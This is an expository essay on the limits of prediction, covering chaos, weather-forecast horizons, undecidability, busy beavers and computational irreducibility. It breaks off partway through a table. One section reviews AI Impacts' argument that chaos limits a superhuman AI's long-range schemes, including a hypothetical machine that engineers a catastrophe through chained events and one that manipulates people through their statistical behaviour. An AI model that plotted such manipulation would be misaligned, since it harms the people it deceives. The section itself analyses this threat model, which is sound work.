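The logistic map, a standard example, replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x), so 0.3 becomes 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. If x is sin²θ for some angle θ, then 4x(1−x) is 4sin²θcos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x grows unevenly but also doubles on average, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

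Suppose the starting error is 10^-10 and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.1. The error has to grow by a factor of a billion, which takes about 30 doublings. Measuring the start a thousand times better buys only about ten more steps:

| Error in the starting value | Steps until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10 |
| 10^-7 | 20 |
| 10^-10 | 30 |
| 10^-13 | 40 |
| 10^-16 | 50 |

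The logistic map can be calculated with a shortcut. After n steps, the angle is 2^n times the starting angle, so one can find the millionth value without calculating the earlier ones, but this requires knowing the starting angle to about 300,000 decimal places. Conway knew the R-pentomino's starting pattern exactly, but he didn't have a shortcut for calculating its later states.

The growth rate is an average, so a particular forecast may stay accurate for more or less time than it suggests. *Deterministic doesn't mean predictable* (Heino, 2016) uses the map with 3.9 in place of 4 as a deliberately silly model of how much a person exercises each day, and compares a true starting value of 50% with a measured value of 50.001%. At 3.9, λ is roughly 0.5 per step, so the formula gives a horizon of about 18 days, but in Heino's plot the two paths separate only around day 35. They stay together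 longer because the curve 3.9x(1−x) is flat at its peak, which is at exactly 50%, so the first step shrinks the error from 10^-5 to about 4 × 10^-10. From there, the formula gives about 39 days, close to what Heino found.

Small errors do not limit the prediction of a closed program whose starting state is known exactly, because the error starts at zero and stays there if the predictor uses the same arithmetic. The formula matters for predicting the outside world and programs that take measurements from it.

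### Lorenz's two results

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz produced two results about prediction that people often treat as one. In 1963 he published a drastically simplified model of the motion of a heated fluid, consisting of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The horizon formula applies to these equations, so longer forecasts require much more precision, but with enough precision a forecast can reach any date.

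In 1969 Edward Lorenz studied a flow with motions of many sizes, from continent-wide weather systems down to small eddies. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. These errors then disturb slightly larger eddies, which disturb still larger ones. A better network of instruments removes errors from the smaller scales, but each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

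The following sum shows why this can set a fixed limit. In one standard description of turbulence, an eddy half as large changes in about 63% of the time. Let T be the time that errors take to spread from weather systems half the size of the largest to the largest themselves. If forecasters know the flow perfectly down to ever smaller scales, the total time before the largest systems become unpredictable is

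```
 T + 0.63T + 0.40T + 0.25T + ...  ≈  2.7T
```

With an illustrative T of five days, the first improvement extends the forecast by five days, the next by about three and the next by about two, and the total never exceeds 13.5 days. In the three-equation system, by contrast, halving the error always extends the forecast by the same amount of time. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the name "butterfly effect" only for the 1969 result, and notes that the 1963 equations, the best-known example of chaos, do not show it.

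The difference affects what "in principle" means. Someone who wants a year's forecast of the three-equation system can work out the precision needed, as Popper required. In a flow of the 1969 kind, a forecast beyond the limit would need exact knowledge, because even the smallest measurement error would rule it out. Better instruments can move the first kind of limit but not the second, which depends on the flow. For real air, even this second limit may not be absolute, because viscosity smooths out motions smaller than about a millimetre and the sum stops there. Beyond that point, improvements in precision would again extend the forecast by equal amounts, but the amounts would be tiny.

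Gershenson (2011), in *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy*, rejects the common view that infinite precision would make chaotic systems predictable. He argues that interactions between the parts of a system generate information that is in neither its rules nor its starting state. This is hard to accept for a closed deterministic system, because its rules and starting state together fix every interaction. He is more convincing when he says that disturbances from outside a modelled area can change the weather within it. For example, a forecaster with perfect data about Europe would still need data about the Atlantic.

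### Testing the limit for weather

The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast individual weather systems more than about two weeks ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this estimate, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later models have raised the two-week limit a little. In some of them, two nearly identical simulations keep diverging for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

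Machine-learning models offer new ways to test the estimate. They are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state leads to the next, whereas conventional models solve equations from physics. Their forecasts are often as good as those of conventional models, or better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared one of them, Pangu-Weather, with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran groups of forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 and measured how far the forecast winds diverged.

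When the starting differences matched the errors forecasters have today, the squared wind differences in ICON grew at a rate of 1.7 per day, so the differences themselves doubled about every 20 hours. By the horizon formula, starting errors a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by about eight days. But when Selz and Craig made the errors that small, ICON's errors grew far faster at first, especially in storms, and much of this advantage was lost. Pangu-Weather's errors kept growing at nearly the old rate. After three days its squared differences had only about tripled and were 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. A researcher who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

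*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six machine-learning models and ten sizes of starting error, with runs of 45 days. In ICON, each reduction in starting error added the same amount of time to the horizon until the errors were about a tenth of today's. Below that, each reduction added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, with the exact number depending on how much error one tolerates. So the formula still describes present-day forecasting, and better measurements would still help.

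None of the six machine-learning models reproduced ICON's behaviour consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit. GraphCast, made by Google DeepMind, levelled off at about 15 days, but this was because rounding errors on the graphics processors that ran it acted as random disturbances larger than the tiny errors under study. Two other models lost their fast initial error growth entirely when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors.

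Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the butterfly effect is probably missing because the training data leave out small, fast motions. They used another of Lorenz's systems, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained twelve networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full detail reproduced the fast growth of errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days. A network can apparently learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without reproducing their errors. The lack of a prediction limit in such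 a network is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere has no limit.

### Can a better starting state double the horizon?

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would let GraphCast forecast well beyond two weeks. They began with a standard reconstruction of the weather at a past moment, ran the model forward and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, adjusted the state slightly, and repeated the process over increasingly long periods.

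Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, they also ran a more precise calculation over 32 days. By a common standard, those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33. Nobody can make such forecasts in real time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim offered them as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argued that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month.

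The adjusted states may improve GraphCast's forecasts without being more accurate, because a slightly wrong start might cancel the model's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the benefit was therefore specific to GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could also use only some of the adjusted data.

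They have since tested the objection more directly. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% of the size of the model, reduced the error on day ten by 71%. With about 90,000 numbers the reduction was 86%, as good as the best starting states. Over the whole ten days, the approaches compared as follows:

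| What Vonich and Hakim adjusted | Reduction in forecast error |
|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| The model, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

Since changing the model and changing the start work equally well, we cannot tell from the improvement which of them was wrong. Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the start only if it helped Pangu-Weather as well. The benefit of the new starts to GraphCast, used without any correction to the model, then fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the correction probably reflects better knowledge of the weather, but much of the original gain does not carry over to another model. They now write that the 30-day result is uncertain evidence for a longer limit, because they cannot tell where real skill ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting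 means adjusting a model so closely to one case that the adjustments are no help with others.

This also weakens the argument in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) that the two-week limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere and that slow, large-scale patterns stay predictable for longer. The argument may well be true, but its main empirical support is the 2025 result that Vonich and Hakim now doubt.

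The evidence for a limit is indirect too, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small disturbance removed. ICON is also a model, Selz and Craig used a single starting date, and their most detailed version needed too much computing power for the 45-day runs. Physics-based models give good reason to expect a limit of two to three weeks for large weather systems, but they do not prove that it exists or establish its exact length.

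### Why averages last longer than single forecasts

A forecaster who can no longer predict individual values of the logistic map can still predict its long-run statistics. From almost any starting value, x spends a third of its steps below 0.25, a third above 0.75 and a third in between, and its long-run average is 0.5. An error in the starting value changes the path but rarely changes these proportions. Charlotte Werndl argued in 2009 that chaotic systems are unpredictable in a distinctive way, because events far enough in the past make almost no difference to the probability of a later one.

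Past the prediction horizon, the average is also a better forecast than a detailed simulation. Suppose daily temperatures vary around their average with variance σ². Always forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of σ². A simulation that has become unrelated to the real weather adds its own variance of σ², so its expected squared error is 2σ².

Weather services use this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. While the forecasts agree, forecasters can be fairly confident. As the forecasts diverge, averaging them cancels many of the details they differ on and keeps what they share. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that ensembles have some skill up to about 23 days ahead, well beyond most estimates for a single forecast.

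Climate forecasts predict typical conditions rather than the weather on individual days. Nobody can tell in January whether it will rain in Paris on 10 July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt gives the city more sunlight then. Such forecasts still need the right rules, since averaging many runs does not remove a mistake about how clouds respond to warming. Leaving small motions out of the training data helps networks forecast next week's weather, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that it may harm networks that simulate the climate over decades.

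An average is useful only to someone whose decision depends on it. An insurer with policies along a whole coast can plan with the expected number of hurricanes per decade, but a town on that coast needs to know whether one will arrive on a particular day.

### Does chaos limit a superhuman predictor?

A more intelligent forecaster could find better rules and calculate faster, but would still have to measure the system's starting state. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a discussion page from a research group on the future of artificial intelligence, concludes that some predictions are beyond any intelligence. It compares three games. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess leaves plenty of room for machines to outplay people. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, because each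 bounce magnifies small errors. Heino repeats a similar estimate for billiards, that predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravitational pull of people standing around the table.

AI Impacts uses this point to argue against some stories about superhuman machines, such as one in which a machine says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe, all as the machine planned. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless if any link in the chain depends on an unpredictable detail.

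Critics can answer that a detail one observer can't predict may be predictable to another with better instruments. Under the horizon formula, making measurements a million times more accurate extends a prediction by the time errors take to double 20 times, whatever the system. If errors double every 20 hours, as in ICON's ordinary forecasts, that is more than two weeks, though the butterfly effect would remove much of the gain. For brains, the same improvement would add less than 14 seconds, because AI Impacts estimates that errors in chaotic networks of neurons grow by a factor of about 2.7 in under a second. AI Impacts also says that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. That doesn't follow from the growth rate alone, because the horizon also depends on how accurate the copy is. The claim applies only to chaotic brain activity, and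 AI Impacts acknowledges that some brain activity is not chaotic.

It is less clear how much this protects people from manipulation. AI Impacts suggests that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear, since a machine could not test its messages on an exact simulation of its target. But advertisers and swindlers rely on what people usually do, without needing to know when each neuron will fire. AI Impacts also points out that statistics can remain predictable when details do not, and a machine could be much better than people at learning those statistics.

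The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more broadly that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, so people helped by narrow AI systems could compete with a far more intelligent machine. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers score higher on cognitive tests than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts discusses this argument and accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains where chaos is strong, but doubts that the gains are close to zero. Finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is itself difficult, and many of the things people are bad at do not seem inherently unpredictable.

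The chess novice who could name the winner without predicting the moves is another reason for caution. A long plan that depends on one exact sequence of events is fragile, but a capable agent can keep observing and correcting its course, and short forecasts may be enough for that. AI Impacts notes that even in pinball, a superhuman player could do better than people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

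## What no program can decide, and what a finite machine leaves open

The builder of a closed program can know its starting state exactly, whereas weather forecasts are partly wrong because measurements are imperfect. Even so, no general method exists for answering some questions about what a program will *ever* do. The best-known of these, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input.

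### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Running a program settles whether it will stop only if it does stop. A program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one or never. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, so we now know that the program would run forever, but settling this one case took years of new mathematics.

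A general method would be a program H that takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "never stops". The standard proof that H cannot exist goes as follows:

1. A program is a piece of text, so it can be the input to another program, or even to itself.
2. Use H to build a new program, q. When q receives the text of a program p, it runs H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text. If H outputs "stops", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "never stops", q stops at once.
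3. Give q its own text. If H outputs "stops", q loops forever. If H outputs "never stops", q stops. H is wrong either way.

The proof turns any proposed predictor into a program that defeats it. An improved predictor may be right about q, but it will be wrong about a new program built from it in the same way. A predictor can avoid mistakes by sometimes giving no answer. If H never makes a mistake, it must run forever when q receives its own text, and then q, which is waiting for H to finish, runs forever too. A person who knows that H never makes a mistake can therefore work out what q does, although H never outputs the answer.

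Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which usually gets credit for this theorem, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved, among other things, that no algorithm can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. One problem easily turns into the other, because a programmer can make a program print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

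### Rice's theorem and its limits

In the early 1950s Henry Rice extended the result from stopping to any property that depends on a program's behaviour and not on how it was written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a file. To find out whether a program p stops, we could write a new program that runs p in a simulation, where it cannot touch real files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if p stops, so running the checker on it would solve the halting problem. No such checker can therefore exist.

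For every checker, there is some program on which it fails. No single program makes every checker fail, because for any given program, either the trivial checker that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is right. The difficulty is knowing which. The proof also doesn't show that most programs are hard to check. The program it uses to make a checker fail contains a copy of that checker, which ordinary programs do not contain.

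People who want assurance about a program can often avoid the problem. If they need to know only whether it will delete a file within its first million steps, they can run it for a million steps. They can use a checker that errs in only one direction, such as one that rejects every dangerous program and some harmless ones. They can also restrict what a program can do, as with the sorting program that could only swap numbers. In a language where every loop repeats a fixed number of times, every program stops.

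So Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent a builder from understanding one particular program, especially one designed to be understood. Nobody designed Tierra's parasites that way, but the theorem does not show that they are beyond understanding, and Ray worked out how they copied themselves.

Undecidability also limits what people can prove about individual programs. Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2024), in *Undecidability in Physics*, explain that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute infinitely many cases of an undecidable problem from whatever axioms they have adopted. Otherwise a program could decide the problem by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the case. The theorem does not identify these cases, and a stronger set of axioms may settle a case that a weaker set leaves open.

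### How gliders and billiard balls inherit the problem

The Game of Life has the same limit because people can build computers in it. A suitable pattern can run any program, provided the grid is unbounded, since a program may need any amount of memory. It can also send a glider to a chosen distant cell if the program stops, and otherwise leave that cell dead. An algorithm that could tell, for every starting pattern, whether a chosen cell will ever come alive would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. An algorithm can still tell whether a cell is alive at a particular step, by running the pattern that far.

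Physicists have used the same method on models of physical systems. They embed a universal computer in the system, so a question about the system becomes a question about whether the computer stops. Moore did this for a single moving particle. He wanted to show that such a system could be unpredictable in a stronger sense than chaos.

Moore calls systems like the logistic map chaotic but not complex. The map's state can be written as an angle that doubles at each step. If the angle is written in binary, as a fraction of a full turn, each doubling moves every digit one place to the left. To find a digit a thousand steps from now, one looks a thousand places further along the current number.

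He made the shift more complicated. At each step, a fixed table specifies how to replace the few digits around the point, and whether to move the whole sequence left or right. One of his tables replaces 1.10 with 0.11 and then shifts everything one place to the left:

```
 start                      ... 0 0 0 1 . 1 0 0 0 ...
 replace 1.10 with 0.11     ... 0 0 0 0 . 1 1 0 0 ...
 shift left                 ... 0 0 0 1 . 1 0 0 0 ...
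```

This sequence returns to itself at once, but others move back and forth irregularly under the same table. A table of this kind can do whatever a Turing machine does, with the digits as the tape and the point marking the position of the head. Moore turned the table into a physical system by encoding the digits in the position of a bouncing particle. Curved mirrors shift the digits by stretching or squeezing the range of possible positions, and finitely many mirrors are enough.

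Whether the particle will ever enter a certain region then amounts to the halting problem, so no algorithm can decide this for every starting position, even when that position is known exactly. In his example, neighbouring paths separate more slowly than exponentially, so the system is not chaotic in the usual sense, although it is undecidable.

Moore used three dimensions and thought simpler systems might not be able to compute. But Miranda and Ramos (2025) have now shown in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls is enough. They chose a Turing machine whose steps are reversible and which never returns to its initial state. The ball starts at right angles to a wall. If the computation stops, the ball hits another wall at right angles, retraces its path to the start and repeats the journey forever. If the computation never stops, the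 path never repeats. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting point on this table, whether the ball's path will repeat.

Nobody could build such a table, because its walls need infinitely many zigzags, which get finer as the head moves away from the start of the tape. When the head is k squares away, the straight pieces of wall are about 3^-(3k+2) times as wide as the interval that encodes the tape. If that interval were a metre wide, the pieces for a head ten squares away would be about 5 × 10^-16 metres wide, which is smaller than a proton.

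Researchers have found undecidable questions in more important models too. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes work by Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf on the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. They invented a quantum material that has a gap if a given computation stops and has none if it runs forever. In 2021 Eva Miranda and three colleagues designed a fluid flow in which nobody can decide, in general, whether a floating object will ever reach a certain region. As with Rice's theorem, these results rule out only a method that works for every case, so theorists may still be able to calculate the spectral gap of a particular material, such as copper.

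All these models contain something infinite, such as a position specified to infinitely many digits or a material with no edges. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues therefore attribute undecidability to the mathematical model rather than the physical system. Physicists who measure a property of a real sample will get some value, even if no algorithm could have derived it from the idealised model.

### Forecasts that reach the thing they describe

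The program q defeats its predictor by acting on a forecast of its own behaviour. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar idea to argue that some behaviour is unpredictable even in a deterministic world. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if it is given the forecast that it will flash green, and green if the forecast is red. A beginner could program it, yet even Laplace's demon would always be wrong if it had to reveal its forecast to the box.

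In one of Scriven's versions, the device has the same information as the predictor, works out the unannounced forecast for itself and then does something else. The outcome depends on whether the device can calculate as fast as the predictor. Revealing the forecast makes speed irrelevant, because the box acts after the forecast however long the predictor took to make it.

Philosophers disagree about what the puzzle shows. Ismael gives two reasons why determinism does not guarantee a successful predictor. First, the laws fix the future only given the state of the *whole* world. However many facts a predictor inside the world has collected, the laws allow for something further away that would change the outcome. Relativity makes this worse because nothing travels faster than light, so the predictor could not yet have detected some of the influences that will affect an event a moment from now.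 Second, the forecast is one of the causes of what happens. To forecast what the box will do, the predictor would have to know its own announcement in advance, but the box does the opposite of whatever the predictor announces.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that determinism is compatible with "take-it-or-leave-it control", a person's ability to go along with a revealed forecast of their behaviour or to defy it. The physicist Seth Lloyd offered a computational explanation of why people think they are free. He compared a person making a decision to a Turing machine, and argued that because of the halting problem, no general technique can tell people whether they will reach a decision at all. Ismael replies that this argument is unnecessary, because even if someone solved the halting problem, a person who learned the result could still act against it.

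She is right that the box is simple and responds promptly. Her point about distant influences matters for Laplace's claim about the universe, but it barely explains this failure. A bystander who hears the announcement can predict the light perfectly while knowing nothing about distant stars. If the predictor and the box were both patterns in the Game of Life, someone outside the grid could calculate what each would do, as long as nothing from the calculation reached the grid. The puzzle therefore limits only forecasts that reach the thing being predicted.

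The program q is closer to Scriven's version because it contains a copy of its predictor, so it can defeat even a predictor that does not announce its prediction. It can run its copy to the end because the halting problem sets no time limit.

Most published forecasts do not face an opponent determined to prove them wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast can come true even when people read it and change their behaviour. Suppose that when forecasters announce that p% of drivers will use a bridge, (80 − 0.6p)% do, because some drivers stay away to avoid the traffic. If the forecasters announce 80%, only 32% will use the bridge, but if they announce 50%, exactly 50% will.

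Such a forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what people do. Let R(p) be the percentage that results from announcing p. The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0, and it cannot be positive when p is 100. Because the difference changes continuously, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 100, and a forecast of that p comes true.

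No forecast announced to the box with two lights can be correct, because there are only two possible forecasts and the box flashes the other colour each time. There is no value in between where the forecast and the outcome could match. Letting the forecaster announce a probability of green does not help if the box flashes red for every forecast above 50% and green for the rest, because the response then jumps from green to red at 50%.

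Grunberg and Modigliani's result guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react. There may also be more than one accurate forecast. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect many others to do so, "there will be a run on the bank" and "there will be no run" can each come true because somebody announced it. In Ismael's extreme example, a predictor must state what answer it is about to display. Any answer is true, so the predictor can pick an answer for its effects. A forecaster with a perfect record may therefore have caused events rather than foreseen them.

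### What changes when the machine is finite

The halting problem is undecidable only for programs with no limit on their memory. A closed deterministic machine with N possible states must repeat a state within N steps, because the starting state and the N that follow make N + 1. Each state has only one successor, so from then on the machine repeats the same cycle.

Every question about what a finite deterministic machine will ever do is decidable. One way to find out whether it will stop or reach a given state is to run two copies, advancing one two steps for every step of the other. Eventually both copies will be in the same state at the same time. By then the faster copy has passed through every state it ever will, so if it has not yet stopped or reached the given state, it never will. The method needs room for both copies, so the computer making the prediction must have more memory than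 the machine it predicts.

A defender of the original argument can therefore point out that the builder of any real computer could, in principle, work out everything its steps determine. But the number of states doubles with every bit of memory. Even a 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10^19 states and, at a billion steps per second, would take 585 years to return to its start.

Consider a Life board of 20 by 20 cells whose opposite edges join, so that a glider leaving on one side comes back on the other. Each of the 400 cells is live or dead, so the board has 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, possible states. In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the whole universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations so far. Even if each operation could process a whole board, that many operations would cover less than half of the states. Symmetry would reduce the work, since many boards are shifted or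 rotated versions of one another, but adding one row and one column multiplies the number of states by more than two trillion.

This number is an upper limit, and most runs come nowhere near it. A lone glider, at four steps per cell, returns to its starting position after 80 steps. Most other patterns on such a small board also soon die out or settle. A question about one starting pattern is therefore usually easy to answer, but a question about all of them, such as which takes the longest to begin repeating, can require far more computation. Someone might answer it with a clever proof, but the method certain to work is to go through the states.

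Researchers disagree about how much undecidability matters if everything people can build or measure is finite. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore thinks it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists use infinite models to understand finite things. For example, they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because they cannot track its molecules.

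Wolpert's view seems right for questions with a deadline, since a captain who wants to know where a drifting boat will be on Friday does not need to know everywhere it will ever go. But undecidability also affects finite calculations, because it rules out any general method for predicting how long they will take.

### The busy beaver problem

Tibor Radó devised the busy beaver problem in 1962. It concerns all the Turing machines that have a given number of internal states and use two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some never stop. People often define the busy beaver value as the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops.

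Anyone who knew the value, or any upper limit on it, could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each one for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. So no algorithm can calculate the values, or even upper limits on them, for every number of states. The values must eventually grow faster than any function a program can calculate.

| Internal states | Longest run that ends, in steps |
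|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine with the longest run in 1989. A laptop can complete the run in about a second, but nobody proved until 2024 that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops. The proof had to show that each of the about 17 trillion five-state machines either stops no later than theirs or never stops. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge removed duplicates, wrote programs that recognise various kinds of endless behaviour, and proved the remaining cases separately. Its members then checked the whole proof with software.

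Observing a machine's behaviour is a poor substitute for such proofs, as an experiment with even smaller machines illustrates. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, ran nearly three million three-state machines on 21 inputs each. They limited each run to 1,000 steps, roughly ten times the four-state busy beaver value. If a machine had not halted on some inputs by then, they used software to predict the missing outputs from the others. In one case the outputs began 3, 6, 9, 12, then a gap, then 18 and 21, and the software filled the gap with 15.

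The guess is sensible, but the machine might take 2,000 steps to produce 15 or might never stop on that input. Zenil and colleagues tested such guesses by running machines for up to 20,000 steps, and sometimes longer. These runs could confirm a guess, but they could not show that a machine would never stop.

For six states the value is unknown and enormous. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). In 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised the lower bound to a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. People know that these machines stop because they found rules describing what a machine does over long stretches, and used them to skip most of the steps. So people can sometimes learn how a program ends even when no computer could finish running it.

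One six-state machine, called Antihydra, shows why finding the exact value would also require new mathematics. It carries out the following procedure. Start with 8, and at each step multiply by 1.5 and round down:

```
 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, ...
```

The machine stops if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers continue to turn up about equally often, as in coin tosses, this will almost certainly never happen. But in 2025 nobody had proved that it never will, and the question resembles well-known unsolved problems about how repeated multiplication affects the digits of a number. Without an answer, nobody can be sure of the six-state value.

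Researchers have built a larger machine, with fewer than 750 states, that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel shows that mathematicians cannot prove this from those axioms.

### Four grades of predictability

The Game of Life has examples of every grade of difficulty. The second row of the table assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. A new proof could make that question much easier, just as proofs settled the five-state busy beaver value. The impossibility in the top row is permanent, but it rules out only a method that works for every pattern, and people may still know the answer for a particular one. The answers in the lower three rows are predictable in principle, but only those in the last row are predictable in practice.

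| Grade | Example from the Game of Life | What prevents a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Deciding, for every pattern on an unbounded grid, whether a chosen cell will ever come alive | Any such method would solve the halting problem |
| An algorithm beyond physical resources | Finding which pattern on a 20 by 20 board takes longest to begin repeating, by going through them all | There are 2.6 × 10^120 states |
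| Feasible but too slow | Working out the R-pentomino at step 1,103 by hand before an article's deadline | The deadline passes before the work is finished |
| Feasible in time | Working out the same step on a modern computer | Nothing |

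## Whether some processes allow no shortcut

The only known way to learn how the R-pentomino ends is to work through its steps. A faster method might exist, since people have found rules that skip most of the steps in some enormous Turing machine runs. But the physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many simple systems have no faster method. If he is right, a builder who knows every rule of such a system must still run it, or do as much work as running it, to learn what it will do.

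### Wolfram's 256 automata

Wolfram studied some of the simplest possible cellular automata. Each is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. People usually draw each new row below the previous one, so the whole history is visible at once.

Three neighbouring cells can have eight arrangements. A rule chooses black or white for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by writing 1 for black and 0 for white, listing the eight results in a fixed order, and reading the list as a binary number:

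| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Rule 30 the list is 00011110, and 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30.

He also sorted the rules into four classes by the patterns they produce. Class 1 rules lead to a uniform row, and class 2 rules to repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 patterns look random. Class 4 patterns mix order and disorder, often with small structures that travel and collide as gliders do. The boundaries between the classes are rough. For example, *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) puts Rule 90 in class 3, but from a single black cell the rule produces a nested pattern, typical of class 2.

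Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible. He wrote in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* that nobody can predict an irreducible system "except by going through as many steps of computation" as the system itself. A faster computer goes through the same steps in less time, so it is not a shortcut in this sense. Wolfram based this on a broader conjecture that any process that does not settle into a constant or oscillating pattern can run any program. He applied the broader conjecture to nature as well as to automata, although mathematicians have proved it for only a few automata.

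### What a shortcut looks like

Tabatabaei Ghomi explains shortcuts with a colony of bacteria. It starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides in two in each generation, and none die. Three algorithms give the number after n generations:

| Algorithm | Method | Work for 30 generations | Work grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add one bacterium for each existing one, generation by generation | 1,073,741,823 additions | 2^n |
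| B | Double the total once per generation | 30 doublings | n |
| C | Calculate 2^n by repeated squaring | 7 multiplications | log n |

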